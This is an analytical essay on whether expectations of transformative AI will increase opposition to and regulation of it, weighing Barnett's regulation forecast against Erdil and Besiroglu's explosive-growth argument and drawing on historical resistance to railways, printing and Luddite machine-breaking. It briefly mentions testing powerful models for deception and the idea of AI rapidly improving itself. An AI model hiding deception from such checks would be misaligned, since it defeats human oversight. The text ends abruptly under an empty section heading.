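# Whether the scale of change expected from advanced AI increases opposition to it

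## Two predictions about very large technological change

Historians, economists and political scientists have long studied resistance to new technology. Workers, established firms, rulers and worried citizens have tried to slow or stop new machines, power sources and medical techniques. At other times, governments have spent heavily to get such technologies sooner. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the subject more important because some researchers expect it to cause unusually large change. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the next few years, predicts that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the coming decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

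*Advanced AI* here means AI that can do at least most of the work that people do for pay. Its most extreme form is *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all mental tasks. If governments and the public come to believe that either is near, opposition and regulation might grow, because a bigger change leaves more people worse off and causes more fear. But it also offers larger gains, which companies and states might want badly enough to override the resistance.

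### What "magnitude" covers

Part of the disagreement arises because "large" can refer to at least four quantities. The *total gain* is the rise in output or welfare that a technology brings to society. *Losses to existing groups* are the income, status or power that particular people lose, such as the wages of those whose jobs disappear. The *winner's advantage* is what the first to develop a technology gains over its rivals. Donald Trump referred to this advantage in a September 2026 speech at the United Nations, quoted in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026), when he said that whoever wins "super intelligence" "wins". A *shared loss* is harm that falls on everyone, including the developer, if the technology goes wrong.

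These quantities can grow at different rates. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them as wages. If AI doubles output and eliminates half of all wages, the total gain is 100 and workers lose 30. If AI instead raises output tenfold and eliminates all wages, the total gain is 900, nine times as large, but workers lose 60, only twice as much, because nobody can lose more in wages than they earn. The gain could in principle compensate every worker fifteen times over, but for a worker who expects no compensation, the loss has doubled from half a wage to a whole one. Neither the total gain nor the wage loss determines the winner's advantage, which depends on how fast rivals can copy the system, or the shared loss, which may be close to zero for a weak system and enormous for one that nobody can control.

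Speed matters separately from scale. Tenfold growth over a century is about 2.3% a year, which would hardly seem unusual to people in rich countries. Over a decade, it is about 26% a year. In the slow case, much of the adjustment happens between generations, as children train for different jobs from their parents. In the fast case, the same people lose their jobs and have to find new ones, which should increase opposition, though legislatures also have less time to act. Predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view about the direction of AI with a view about its speed and scale, as Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, and one can accept the first while doubting the second.

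The political outcome also needs to be split into opposition and restraint. *Opposition* means attitudes or actions against developing or deploying a technology, whether by the public, interest groups or officials. *Restraint* means that the technology is actually delayed, limited or abandoned. A technology can spread even though most people dislike it, or spread slowly because of cost or habit when hardly anyone opposes it. A prediction of more opposition and a prediction of little restraint may therefore both be right.

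### Regulation that grows with impact

Matthew Barnett (2023), who writes on AI forecasting, argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that society responds to powerful technologies without special prompting. He was disputing a common premise in stories about AI catastrophe, that humanity will be more or less asleep until it is too late. He cited recent events: President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain was hosting an international summit, Congress had held a hearing, leading scientists had signed a statement on the risk of extinction, and an open letter had asked for a pause in training larger models. All of this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and its economic effects were tiny.

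From there, Barnett extrapolated that society would adopt broad safety rules as powerful systems came into wide use, as it had for many earlier technologies, and that the rules would become stricter and broader as capabilities rose and the public grew more afraid of losing control. In a comment under the essay, Barnett stated the general expectation behind this prediction: "governments will generally regulate a new scary technology that comes out by default".

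Three reasons support the extrapolation. People think ahead and often, though not always, take advice from well-informed experts. They naturally care about AI not killing everyone. And AI will improve continuously and noticeably over years, so researchers can demonstrate failures on real systems and regulators can adjust. The extrapolation depends heavily on this last reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, once pictured a small team whose program improves itself from obscurity to dominance in weeks or hours. Nobody would regulate AI in that scenario, because nobody outside the team would have noticed anything to regulate. By 2023, Barnett considered the scenario very unlikely.

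The essay also gave a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Examples included testing a model in a simulated environment, checking its answers with a second "lie detector" model, and examining its internal workings for hidden motives. A footnote in the LessWrong version raises the range to around 75–94% if transformative AI, roughly AI that remakes the economy, arrives before 2035. That difference is the closest the essay comes to quantifying the claim that a larger change brings a stronger response.

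Barnett expected rules of the sort that mainstream safety researchers might write, not a halt, and worried mainly that legislators would act hastily and get the rules wrong. Barnett's precedent is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong support from both parties to stop copyright violations. The act criminalised bypassing digital locks even where no copying took place. In the terms above, the argument depends mostly on shared loss, the fear of losing control. Barnett says little about lost wages, and less about what happens when the total gain or the winner's advantage grows alongside the fear.

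Harrison Durland, in a comment on the essay, feared that action would "get delayed, watered down, and/or diverted" to lesser risks before the government moved on to its next crisis. He also asked for base rates on how often a lot of political talk leads to real action, which Barnett had not offered. Part of Durland's fear came true fairly soon, when Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025. Barnett's claim was about a trajectory over many years, so one reversal does not settle the matter, but the order was the essay's main example.

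Some commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, raised another objection. They argued that governments had acted in 2023 because safety advocates had pushed hard for it, so the trend might fade if the advocates stopped. Another commenter replied that China had regulated recommendation algorithms and then generative AI although worries about extinction had less influence there, and that legislators had begun work on the European Union's AI Act before such worries were widespread. These examples partly answer the objection because they show a general appetite for regulation, but the same commenter conceded that concern about catastrophe had shaped key parts of Biden's order.

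One commenter objected that highly profitable industries routinely capture their regulators, and that tobacco and asbestos companies held off serious limits for decades. If so, industries with more to gain can delay regulation for longer, and the response Barnett expects may weaken just as AI becomes important. Another commenter pointed out that regulation could not keep pace if AI began to improve itself quickly. Barnett replied by restating his prediction more sharply, saying that existing policies dated from a time when AI barely touched ordinary life and would become much stricter once it did.

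### A gain too large to refuse

The opposite expectation comes from economics. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI that can broadly replace human labour would make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now, and considered regulation among the reasons it might not. They thank Barnett for feedback, so the two positions do not come from rival camps.

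They define *explosive growth* as a year in which gross world product, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak as the baseline excludes a rebound after a disaster. Ordinarily, the definition means growth of more than 30% a year, compared with about 3% in recent years. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in just over two and a half years and is nearly fourteen times as large after ten.

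Growth could reach such rates if labour stopped being scarce. Investment can add machines but not workers, which limits how fast output can rise. If AI can do the work of people, investment can add labour too. In one simple model with no technological progress, Erdil and Besiroglu put the computing cost of one human-equivalent AI worker at about $15,000, and found that growth passes 30% a year once society invests roughly a fifth of its output. The cost figure rests on a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. With an estimate ten times higher, explosive growth looked unlikely at the hardware prices of the time.

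Partial automation might be enough for a large one-off jump in output. Let f be the share of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply, and let ρ, a negative number, measure how much those tasks limit total output (the more negative, the tighter the limit). If AI labour on the automated tasks is practically unlimited, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). With a tenth of tasks left to people and ρ at −1, output rises a hundredfold. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the assumption of unlimited AI labour is generous, and they consider this argument weaker than their others. Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

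Erdil and Besiroglu list three ways governments could try to prevent such a change. They could restrict or tax very large training runs, forbid AI in certain activities such as court work or unsupervised medicine, or read copyright law so strictly that developers run short of data. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that regulation looked more feasible in 2023 than a decade earlier, because leading systems had come to need huge amounts of computing hardware, which is hard to hide, and that large, visible failures could scare people into action.

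They weigh two incentives and a trend against this. The economic gain would be orders of magnitude larger than that of any other recent innovation, so governments would have strong reasons to allow deployment. Better AI could also become a matter of national security, which would weaken any agreement between states. The trend is that the technology gets cheaper. By one estimate they cite, from computer vision and with wide error margins, the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every nine months, while the price of computation halves about every two and a half years. At those rates, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $27 million in three years. A rule that covers a handful of companies this year would have to cover hundreds of organisations later, and enforcing it would require more and more surveillance.

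Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect the politics of AI to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy, because states have cooperated on weapons to some extent without stopping their spread, and the motives for adopting AI look more like those for having a bomb than those for building a power station. The comparison is weaker on enforcement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that limits on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, and that AI has no physical bottleneck of that kind. If anything, this difference supports Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, because it suggests that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons were. However, computing hardware is concentrated, which makes AI easier to control for as long as that lasts.

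Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth. By their standard, restrictions would block it only if they held growth near its historical rate for several decades over most of the world. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay the economic impact of AI. A ten-year delay would not count as a block, though few technologies have faced restraint on that scale.

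The historical support is thin, as they admit, because few if any past technologies could raise output tenfold, so there is little record of attempts to regulate one. The nearest candidates are the farming techniques of the Neolithic and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. For the latter, they describe how England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers still carried people, machines and blueprints out from the 1780s to the 1840s, when England repealed the bans. This is good evidence that valuable technology leaks across borders. But it is little evidence about whether a country can restrain a technology that its own people fear, because England wanted to keep its lead and was not trying to hold the machines back at home.

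Another problem is that a gain to society is not automatically a gain to the officials who decide whether to allow the technology, or to the groups they depend on. Erdil and Besiroglu mostly treat a state as if it wanted whatever makes the country richer and safer.

### How large a change people now expect

Forecasts have changed a good deal since both arguments appeared. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep the AI and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

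Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, with AI responsible for most of the increase. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model forecasts had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

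Others expect a large change at a much slower pace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building products, and both from the adoption and spread of those products through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the economic and social effects to take decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan keep the claim about these limits while expecting capabilities to keep improving quickly.

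The two sides disagree less than their dates suggest. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the work of building better AI. Lifland and colleagues think they can see such a break coming. Narayanan doubts that Anthropic's automation figures show one, and points to software engineering, where many teams have let AI write nearly all of their code but ship products only moderately faster and still need engineers.

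Both forecasts depend on politics. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, but they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kapoor and colleagues count regulation and political pushback among the bottlenecks, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example. So the amount of restraint affects the size of the change, as well as being affected by it.

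They also notice a problem for any simple link between the scale of change people expect from AI and their opposition to it. Many chief executives of AI companies believe that superintelligence will transform society whatever the obstacles, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who want the technology slowed.

Barnett's prediction assumes that the public and regulators will have years to learn from visible improvements in AI. They have had three such years since 2023, but if Lifland and colleagues are right, there may be little more than one left before AI takes over AI research. If the slower forecast is right, opponents have decades to organise, and overruling them would gain less in any given year.

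### What would count as evidence

Both predictions can come true. A government could require every test for deception on Barnett's list while output grows by 30% a year. The predictions conflict only if rules become strict enough to make a country lose a large part of the gain or its lead over a rival.

Barnett's view would gain support if rules tightened as systems became more capable, and kept tightening even when compliance was expensive and competitors had not tightened theirs. Cases where safety advocates had little influence would be especially strong evidence, because the tightening could not be attributed solely to them. Longer delays for past technologies that people expected to cause more upheaval would also support the view.

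Erdil and Besiroglu's prediction would be supported if governments loosened their rules, or wrote exemptions into them, as estimates of the gain rose and officials began to talk about rivals. If the prediction is right, bans should also survive mainly where little is lost by giving up the technology, and be evaded elsewhere. A rise in public hostility would not count against the prediction if deployment continued anyway.

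| | Favours Barnett | Favours Erdil and Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on the most capable systems | Become stricter as capability rises | Become looser, or gain exemptions, as the expected gain rises |
| A rival pushes ahead | Limits stay in place | Officials cite the rival and drop the limits |
| Public opposition grows | Binding limits follow | Deployment continues |
| Enforcement | Holds even when evasion would pay | Fails through smuggling, relocation or cheaper methods |

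Some evidence is easy to misread. Opinion polls measure opposition but do not directly measure restraint. Slow adoption may occur without political resistance, because organisations change slowly. Lists of great inventions make resistance look more futile than it was, because the technologies people remember as enormous are mostly ones that were adopted, while those stopped early never had the chance to show how much they would have added.

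The harder problem is that all the components are rising together in AI. When a government tightens or relaxes its rules, it may be responding to job losses, fear of catastrophe, hope of growth or a foreign competitor, and one can seldom tell which from the decision alone. Cases in which some components were present without the others are more useful, such as a machine that destroyed particular workers' livelihoods and threatened nobody else, or a weapon that offered a state a large advantage but no income for its citizens.

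## Why rulers and established industries block new technology

Many past governments turned down technologies that would have made their countries richer. Economists offer two main explanations. One is that people who would lose income, such as the owners of older machines, press the government to protect them. The other is that rulers could tax the new wealth but might lose power before they benefit from it. If a change is very large, the larger total gain makes it easier to compensate people for lost income, but a ruler who has lost power still cannot enforce a promise of compensation.

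### Owners of old skills and machines

Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, argues that people resist new technology because many skills and machines are useful for only one thing. The simplest economic models leave out this resistance because they assume that displaced workers immediately find equally good jobs and that owners put their capital to another use. People whose skills or machines have no other use would lose in open competition, so they resist through licensing, safety rules, tariffs and sometimes violence. In 1561, for example, a coppersmith in Nuremberg invented an improved lathe. Under the influence of the metal turners' guild, the city council made him promise not to sell it outside his own craft, and then threatened to imprison anyone who sold one.

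In Mokyr's account, the outcome of a fight over new technology depends partly on the stakes and on how well each side is organised. People resist harder when the skill or machine they stand to lose is more valuable, and innovators fight back harder when the gain to society is larger. Most of the benefit goes to consumers, who each gain a little and rarely organise. The losers often share a trade, a town and a guild, which makes it easier for them to organise.

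Scribes' guilds resisted the printing press in the 1460s, but their resistance did not last, because the benefits were vast and scribes could presumably find work as clerks. The later printers' guilds were far more powerful and kept printing technology almost unchanged until the Industrial Revolution. As late as 1772, the master printers of Basel used the law to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts. A modest improvement to the press therefore met more effective resistance than the press itself had, although the printers' better organisation explains at least part of the difference.

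The printers had once been newcomers themselves. *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996) models this pattern mathematically. In the model, successful innovators gain enough political influence to get later technologies prohibited. Innovation resumes only as these incumbents leave the economy, so the country goes through long cycles of stagnation and growth. Opposition can also come from outside a small elite. Their earlier paper, *Choosing Not To Grow* (1992), models growth as something people vote on, and those whose skills would lose value in a growing economy vote against it.

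### Which technologies lobbies can stop

In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2006), Comin and Hobijn model when this kind of pressure succeeds. The producer of an old technology in the model offers legislators money to regulate a new one heavily, which raises its cost. The producer will pay at most the profit from keeping the market a little longer. Legislators accept if the payment covers the trouble of passing the rule and the risk of losing office over it. But if the new technology is far better than the old one, customers will buy it even at the higher cost, so the producer gains nothing by paying for the rule. A rule that doubles the cost of a new machine may protect the old one if the new machine is 50% more productive, but not if it is ten times as productive.

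The model therefore predicts that lobbies delay only modest advances, and only in countries where legislators' help is cheap. Comin and Hobijn tested this with data on the spread of 20 technologies in 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001. They had no direct measure of lobbying, so they sorted the technologies by how much each improved on its predecessor. They classed the telegraph as having no close competitor because it cut the time needed to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes. They classed steamships as having one because, as late as 1893, they were only 20% faster than the best sailing ships.

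They then looked at four features of government that should affect the price of a legislator's help. Democracy and effective courts should raise it, because legislators who take bribes risk losing their seats or going to prison. Military rule and a legislature that answers to nobody above it should lower the price. If lobbying matters, these features should affect the spread of steamships more than the spread of the telegraph. Good government might also help new technology in general, but that would speed up the spread of both, so comparing the two removes this effect.

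All four features had the predicted effect. Comin and Hobijn estimate that lobbying accounts for about half of the variation in how widely countries adopted technologies with close predecessors, after allowing for each technology's usual path over time. But parts of this result are fragile. When they also controlled for all lasting differences between countries, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and were no longer statistically significant. Only the legislature's freedom still clearly mattered. The effect of military rule was more robust in a second version of the analysis, which singled out old technologies with high fixed costs and therefore few producers to organise.

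Sorting the technologies also involved judgement. Aeroplanes count as a modest advance because by 1940 they had made travel only four or five times faster. Industrial robots, which raised productivity by up to four times, count as a large advance because they also made manufacturing more flexible.

In one of the cases behind the statistics, Japan had caught up with France in telephones per person by the early 1930s. The military then took effective control of the government, and domestic producers successfully lobbied for limits on foreign investment, which had been bringing in better telephone technology. The gap with France reopened and did not close until 1960. Comin and Hobijn blame the lobbying, but Japan also fought and lost a major war in those years, and the gap lasted for 15 years after military rule ended, so lobbying is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

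### A ruler who might lose office

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) argue that whether a powerful group blocks a technology depends more on the threat to its power than on the threat to its income. A group powerful enough to stop a technology should also be powerful enough to tax it. If the group kept its power, it could let the country get richer and take a share that more than covered its own losses. But nobody can credibly promise to keep paying a group once it has lost power. Rulers therefore block a beneficial technology because it makes their own removal more likely, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the *political replacement effect*.

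Their model has one ruler and many citizens, who go through the same steps in every period:

1. Each citizen can produce an output of A with the existing technology.
2. The ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology, which costs nothing and multiplies output by α. An α of 1.3 means a gain of 30%.
3. Chance determines what it would cost the country to replace the ruler, as a share of A.
4. The citizens see this cost and either keep or replace the ruler.
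5. If they choose a new ruler, that ruler decides whether to adopt the technology.
6. Whoever is in power taxes output.

A new ruler always adopts the technology, because the citizens have already made their choice for that period and higher output brings in more tax. The conflict is only over whether the existing ruler adopts it.

The country's loss from replacing the ruler could come from disorder or from giving up an experienced government. The loss is negative if the ruler is so incompetent that the country would do better with someone else. If the ruler adopts the technology, the loss is equally likely to fall anywhere between μ − ½ and μ + ½, so μ is the ruler's average advantage over a challenger. If the ruler refuses it, the range is just as wide but its average is γμ. Here γ is at least 1 and measures how much more secure the ruler is without the technology, for instance because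 no factories have created a new class of merchants or workers who want a say in government.

If the ruler has adopted the technology, the citizens will have it whoever is in charge. They replace the ruler only if the cost of doing so is negative, so the ruler survives with probability ½ + μ. If the ruler has refused the technology, a new ruler would bring a gain of α − 1, and the citizens replace the ruler whenever the cost is less than that gain. The ruler then survives with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Both probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1.

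Tax revenue rises in proportion to output, so holding office is worth α times as much after adoption. The ruler blocks the technology if the safer position with the old revenue is worth more than the riskier one with the new revenue:

½ + γμ − (α − 1) > α(½ + μ)

Collecting the terms and dividing by μ gives

γ > α + 1.5(α − 1)/μ

Suppose μ is 0.2, so a ruler who adopts the technology has a 70% chance of surviving. The ruler blocks a technology that raises output by 5% if γ is above 1.425, but blocks one that raises output by 30% only if γ is above 3.55. If α exceeds about 1.43, the ruler never blocks, because a 70% chance of 1.43 times the old revenue is worth as much as a certainty of the old revenue.

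A larger total gain weakens a ruler's motive to block a technology because it increases the revenue a surviving ruler can collect and gives citizens more reason to remove a ruler who refuses. A larger threat to the ruler's power, meaning a higher γ, strengthens the motive. If a technology increases both the gain and the threat, the motive could become stronger or weaker. With μ at 0.2, every additional ten percentage points of gain raise the threshold for γ by 0.85, so rulers have a stronger motive to block bigger technologies only if γ rises faster than that.

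### Political competition and the spoils of office

Acemoglu and Robinson find a U-shaped relationship between political competition and the adoption of new technology. Rulers are likely to adopt it when competition is very weak or very strong, and least likely in between, so greater security does not always lead them to block more. The table shows this for a technology that raises output by 10%, with γ equal to 2.

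| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Survives after adopting | Survives after refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (strong competition) | 60% | 60% | Adopts |
| 0.3 (some competition) | 80% | 100% | Blocks |
| 0.45 (little competition) | 95% | 100% | Adopts |

With strong competition, the ruler gains no safety by refusing, because citizens who want the technology can easily find someone who will provide it. With little competition, the ruler is nearly safe either way, so it is better to allow the technology and collect the extra tax. In the middle row, refusing makes the ruler 20 percentage points safer, which is worth more than 10% extra revenue. An autocrat whose position weakens slightly may therefore become more hostile to new technology, even though a ruler in a fully competitive system would be less hostile to it.

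Rulers also often have income that does not depend on the new technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs. A ruler with μ at 0.2 and γ at 3 who faces a 30% gain survives with a probability of 70% after adopting and 80% after refusing. If tax revenue is 1 and only the next period matters, adopting is worth 0.91 and refusing 0.80, so the ruler adopts. If the office also brings a fixed rent of 2, adopting is worth 70% of 3.3, or 2.31, and refusing is worth 80% of 3, or 2.40, so the ruler blocks. The technology's benefits are the same, but the ruler has more to lose by leaving office.

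In this version of the model, blocking can end by itself. Citizens still occasionally replace a ruler, and the new ruler adopts the technology. Output rises with each replacement until tax revenue outweighs the fixed rents. From then on even established rulers adopt new technology, although Acemoglu and Robinson warn that this could take a very long time. A better-educated workforce shortens the wait by increasing the gain from technology relative to the rents. A foreign threat can also shorten it, because a backward country is easier to invade.

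### Railways in Russia and Austria-Hungary

In 1800, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia had similar amounts of industry per person. They scored 8, 7 and 6 on an index by the economic historian Paul Bairoch that sets Britain in 1900 at 100. By 1913, Germany had reached 85, Austria-Hungary 32 and Russia 20. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that differences in how rulers viewed industry explain much of this divergence.

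Count Kankrin, finance minister to Nicholas I of Russia, rejected railway proposals because railways would encourage "frequent and useless travel". The government feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities and that trains would help them move around. Trains ran from St Petersburg to the palace town of Tsarskoye Selo from 1837 and to Moscow from 1851, but the network was still tiny for such a huge country. Acemoglu and Robinson slightly understate it when they write that Russia built only one line during Nicholas's reign, from 1825 to 1855. After Russia's defeat in the Crimean War, Alexander II began building railways on a large scale and freed the serfs. The earlier fears turned out to be reasonable, as industry created an urban working class that went on strike in 1902 and 1903 and helped bring about the revolution of 1905.

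Emperor Francis I of Austria turned down a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and Austria had no steam railway until after his death in 1835. High officials also opposed large factories because they expected industrial workers to spread revolutionary ideas. The policy changed only after the revolution of 1848, when the state freed the peasants and began to promote industry vigorously.

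These are the best cases for the political replacement effect, because the people who blocked the railways gave the danger of revolution as their reason. Economic motives may also have played a part, since landowners in both empires lived off peasants who owed them labour, and factories would have given those peasants somewhere else to work.

Britain is harder to explain by lost income alone, because landowners controlled Parliament and did not try to stop industrialisation, even though it reduced land values. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, landowners were secure enough in power that they did not need to block it. The House of Lords protected their interests, and the voting reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884 reduced their power only gradually. Many also had money in trade, so they had less to lose. In the United States, by contrast, competition for office was intense. In the 1828 presidential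 election, 56% of adult white men voted. Governments subsidised railways heavily because voters wanted them.

Germany is especially informative because the same elite changed its position. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Prussia's landowning nobles, the Junkers, opposed industry in the east, and the Prussian state was suspicious of railways. From the 1850s, the Junkers allied with industrialists in what was later known as the coalition of iron and rye. After German unification in 1871, Prussia held 17 of the 58 votes in the upper chamber, enough for its conservatives to block most laws they disliked. With their power secure, the Junkers largely stopped resisting. But they also obtained tariffs that propped up the price of their grain, so protection of their income explains the change about as well as security of their power.

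### Doubts about the evidence

Acemoglu and Robinson judge from history how secure each ruler was and how much a technology threatened that ruler. They do not measure either, and they make these judgments knowing what each ruler went on to do. This is a problem for the cases of the Ottoman Empire and China, whose rulers look extremely powerful yet resisted change. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that these rulers were weaker than they seemed. Opponents of military and tax reform deposed Sultan Selim III in 1807, for example, and China's Manchu emperors were descended from foreign conquerors and constantly worried about unrest. This is plausible, but if rulers can be reclassified as insecure once it is known that they blocked something, hardly any case could count against the theory.

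China's shortage of railways in the nineteenth century has several possible explanations. At the end of the century China had only 829 kilometres of track, while Spain, with about 5% of China's area, had 13 times as much. Comin and Hobijn attribute this to lobbying by boat owners and by officials who profited from shipping tax rice along the canals. They also note that freight trains were only two or three times as fast as canal boats, so canals were a close competitor. Scholars whom Acemoglu and Robinson cite emphasise the government's concern with keeping control. Frieden and Silve (2022), in *The political reception of innovations*, say that railways would have let foreign goods into local markets, at the expense of the Chinese elite. All of these motives may have contributed, and the small amount of track is consistent with each of them.

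Frieden and Silve also weaken the argument that a powerful group would rather tax a new technology than block it. Producers can hide what they make or move it abroad, and the group may have to share the revenue with others. Even a completely secure elite might then block a technology that competes with its own property. In the earlier example, μ was 0.2 and the technology raised output by 30%. If tax revenue rises by only 5%, the ruler blocks the technology if γ is above about 2.7, down from 3.55 when revenue grew as fast as output.

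In their model, the elite reacts more strongly the more of the economy a technology affects. It opposes technologies that compete with what it owns and supports those that make its property more valuable. In Argentina, railways made estates more profitable by carrying wheat and beef from the plains to the ports. Landowners there encouraged railway building, unlike the Chinese officials who tore up track, and by 1914 Argentina's network was roughly as long as Britain's.

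### If AI threatens the people who decide

Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) draws a parallel between the uneven spread of industrial technology in the nineteenth century and today's decisions about AI. None of the models above was built with AI in mind, so applying them to AI means extrapolating well beyond the evidence.

In the model of the political replacement effect, rulers would rarely block a technology as valuable as the one Erdil and Besiroglu describe. If AI multiplied tax revenue by ten, a ruler who was certain to stay in power by refusing it would still adopt it unless doing so cut the chance of staying in power below 10%. Real rulers are probably more cautious. The model assumes that ten times the revenue is ten times as good, and that a ruler who loses power receives nothing but suffers no further harm. A dictator who is already rich may care much more about avoiding prison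 or execution than about getting more money.

AI could also make rulers either more or less secure. The model assumes that adopting a new technology never makes a ruler harder to replace, a reasonable assumption for factories that brought workers together in cities. But advanced AI might help a government watch its opponents, or do the work of officials and soldiers who could refuse orders. Rulers would then want it for political as well as economic reasons. However, a company with superintelligence might become a rival to the government.

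A government in that position could also try to take the technology over instead of blocking it or letting it spread. Frieden and Silve find that elites gain more from a takeover when a technology is easy to move abroad and expensive to start producing, which describes the most capable AI systems fairly well. A takeover works only if the elite can run or copy the technology, so a state without its own AI researchers might only be able to tax it.

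Professions such as law and medicine have a legal protection that many older industries lacked, because certain tasks are often reserved for people with a licence. Comin and Hobijn's reasoning implies that professionals can delay AI that is slightly better or cheaper than they are, but not AI that is vastly better. This may underestimate the professions, because in Comin and Hobijn's model regulation only makes a new technology more expensive, whereas a licensing law can forbid its use altogether. Most of the technologies in their data also competed with other machines, whose owners have fewer votes than the doctors and lawyers in a large country.

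Acemoglu and Robinson's model fits AI worst in its treatment of voters. It assumes that a new technology makes every citizen richer by the same proportion, so the public always wants it and punishes a ruler who blocks it. If most voters expect AI to take their wages without compensation, a politician who restricts it becomes more secure, and competition for office encourages blocking. A promise of compensation might not reassure voters because, like a ruler offered a payment to step aside, they could struggle to enforce it later. Their power over those who would have to pay comes partly from their ability to strike, and strikes achieve little once employers no longer need the workers.

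## Workers' resistance to labour-saving machines

Most English workers in the early nineteenth century could not vote, and until 1824 the law banned trade unions. Some of those who stood to lose work or pay to new machines broke them. Two well-documented waves of these attacks, by textile workers from 1811 and by farm labourers from 1830, both give some idea of whether people resist more when they have more to lose, and whether resistance keeps the machines out.

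### The Luddites

The Luddites were skilled textile workers who attacked machines in the Midlands and northern England, mostly between 1811 and 1816. They often signed their threats as Ned Ludd, supposedly an apprentice who had smashed his knitting frame with a hammer. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, rejects the popular idea that they hated technology in general. They targeted particular machines, which differed by region.

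In Nottinghamshire, the attackers were framework knitters, who made stockings on frames that most of them rented. They objected to wide frames, which produced flat cloth that could be cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. Knitters had long accepted wide frames for making other goods, such as pantaloons, as Randall explains in *‘Engines of Mischief’* (2006). But making stockings this way took much less skill, so the hosiers, the merchants who supplied the work, could employ women and half-trained apprentices at lower rates.

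In early 1811, the knitters began by breaking into workshops in the village of Arnold and disabling the frames by removing small wires. The hosiers refused to compromise, and on 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd at Arnold smashed 50 frames by Randall's count, or 63 according to Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*. Two weeks later, after many more frames had been broken, a meeting of hosiers recommended that the trade pay the "old prices" for properly made stockings. The agreement seems to have held over the summer, but it collapsed in the autumn as trade got worse. By the time the attacks died down in 1812, the Luddites had broken more than 800 frames.

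In Yorkshire, the most active Luddites were croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds. They mainly attacked shearing frames, which mechanised this job. In and around Manchester, Luddites attacked steam-powered looms. These stood in large factories, so the attackers needed big crowds, which they often found during food riots.

Workers' threatening letters show that their demands depended on how much a machine threatened their work. In March 1812, a letter warned George Rowbottom, a Nottinghamshire hosier, to give out work only at "full price" and "proper size" if he did not want to hang. A letter to a Mr Smith in Yorkshire told him to pull down his shearing frames by the end of the following week, or 300 men would come and destroy them. The knitters would accept a machine if the hosiers paid properly and kept up quality, but the croppers wanted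 the shearing frames gone because the frames did their work.

The most notorious violence also occurred in Yorkshire. After a failed attack on Rawfolds Mill, George Mellor and other croppers murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. This fits the idea that workers who face outright replacement resist more fiercely. But Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, argues that historians have underestimated the violence in Nottinghamshire. Roberts counted 151 incidents in the East Midlands up to February 1812. Nearly a quarter were not frame-breaking, and half of those were arson.

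The government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottinghamshire, which the Home Secretary called a larger force than any local disturbance had ever required. Frey and Rahbari (2019), in *Automation and its enemies*, put the total sent against machine-breakers at 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's armies in the Peninsular War in 1808. In 1812, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The knitters' leader Gravener Henson, who preferred legal methods, persuaded Parliament to consider a bill against some of the worst practices in the trade, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, but the bill did not become law.

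### Machines, wages and food prices

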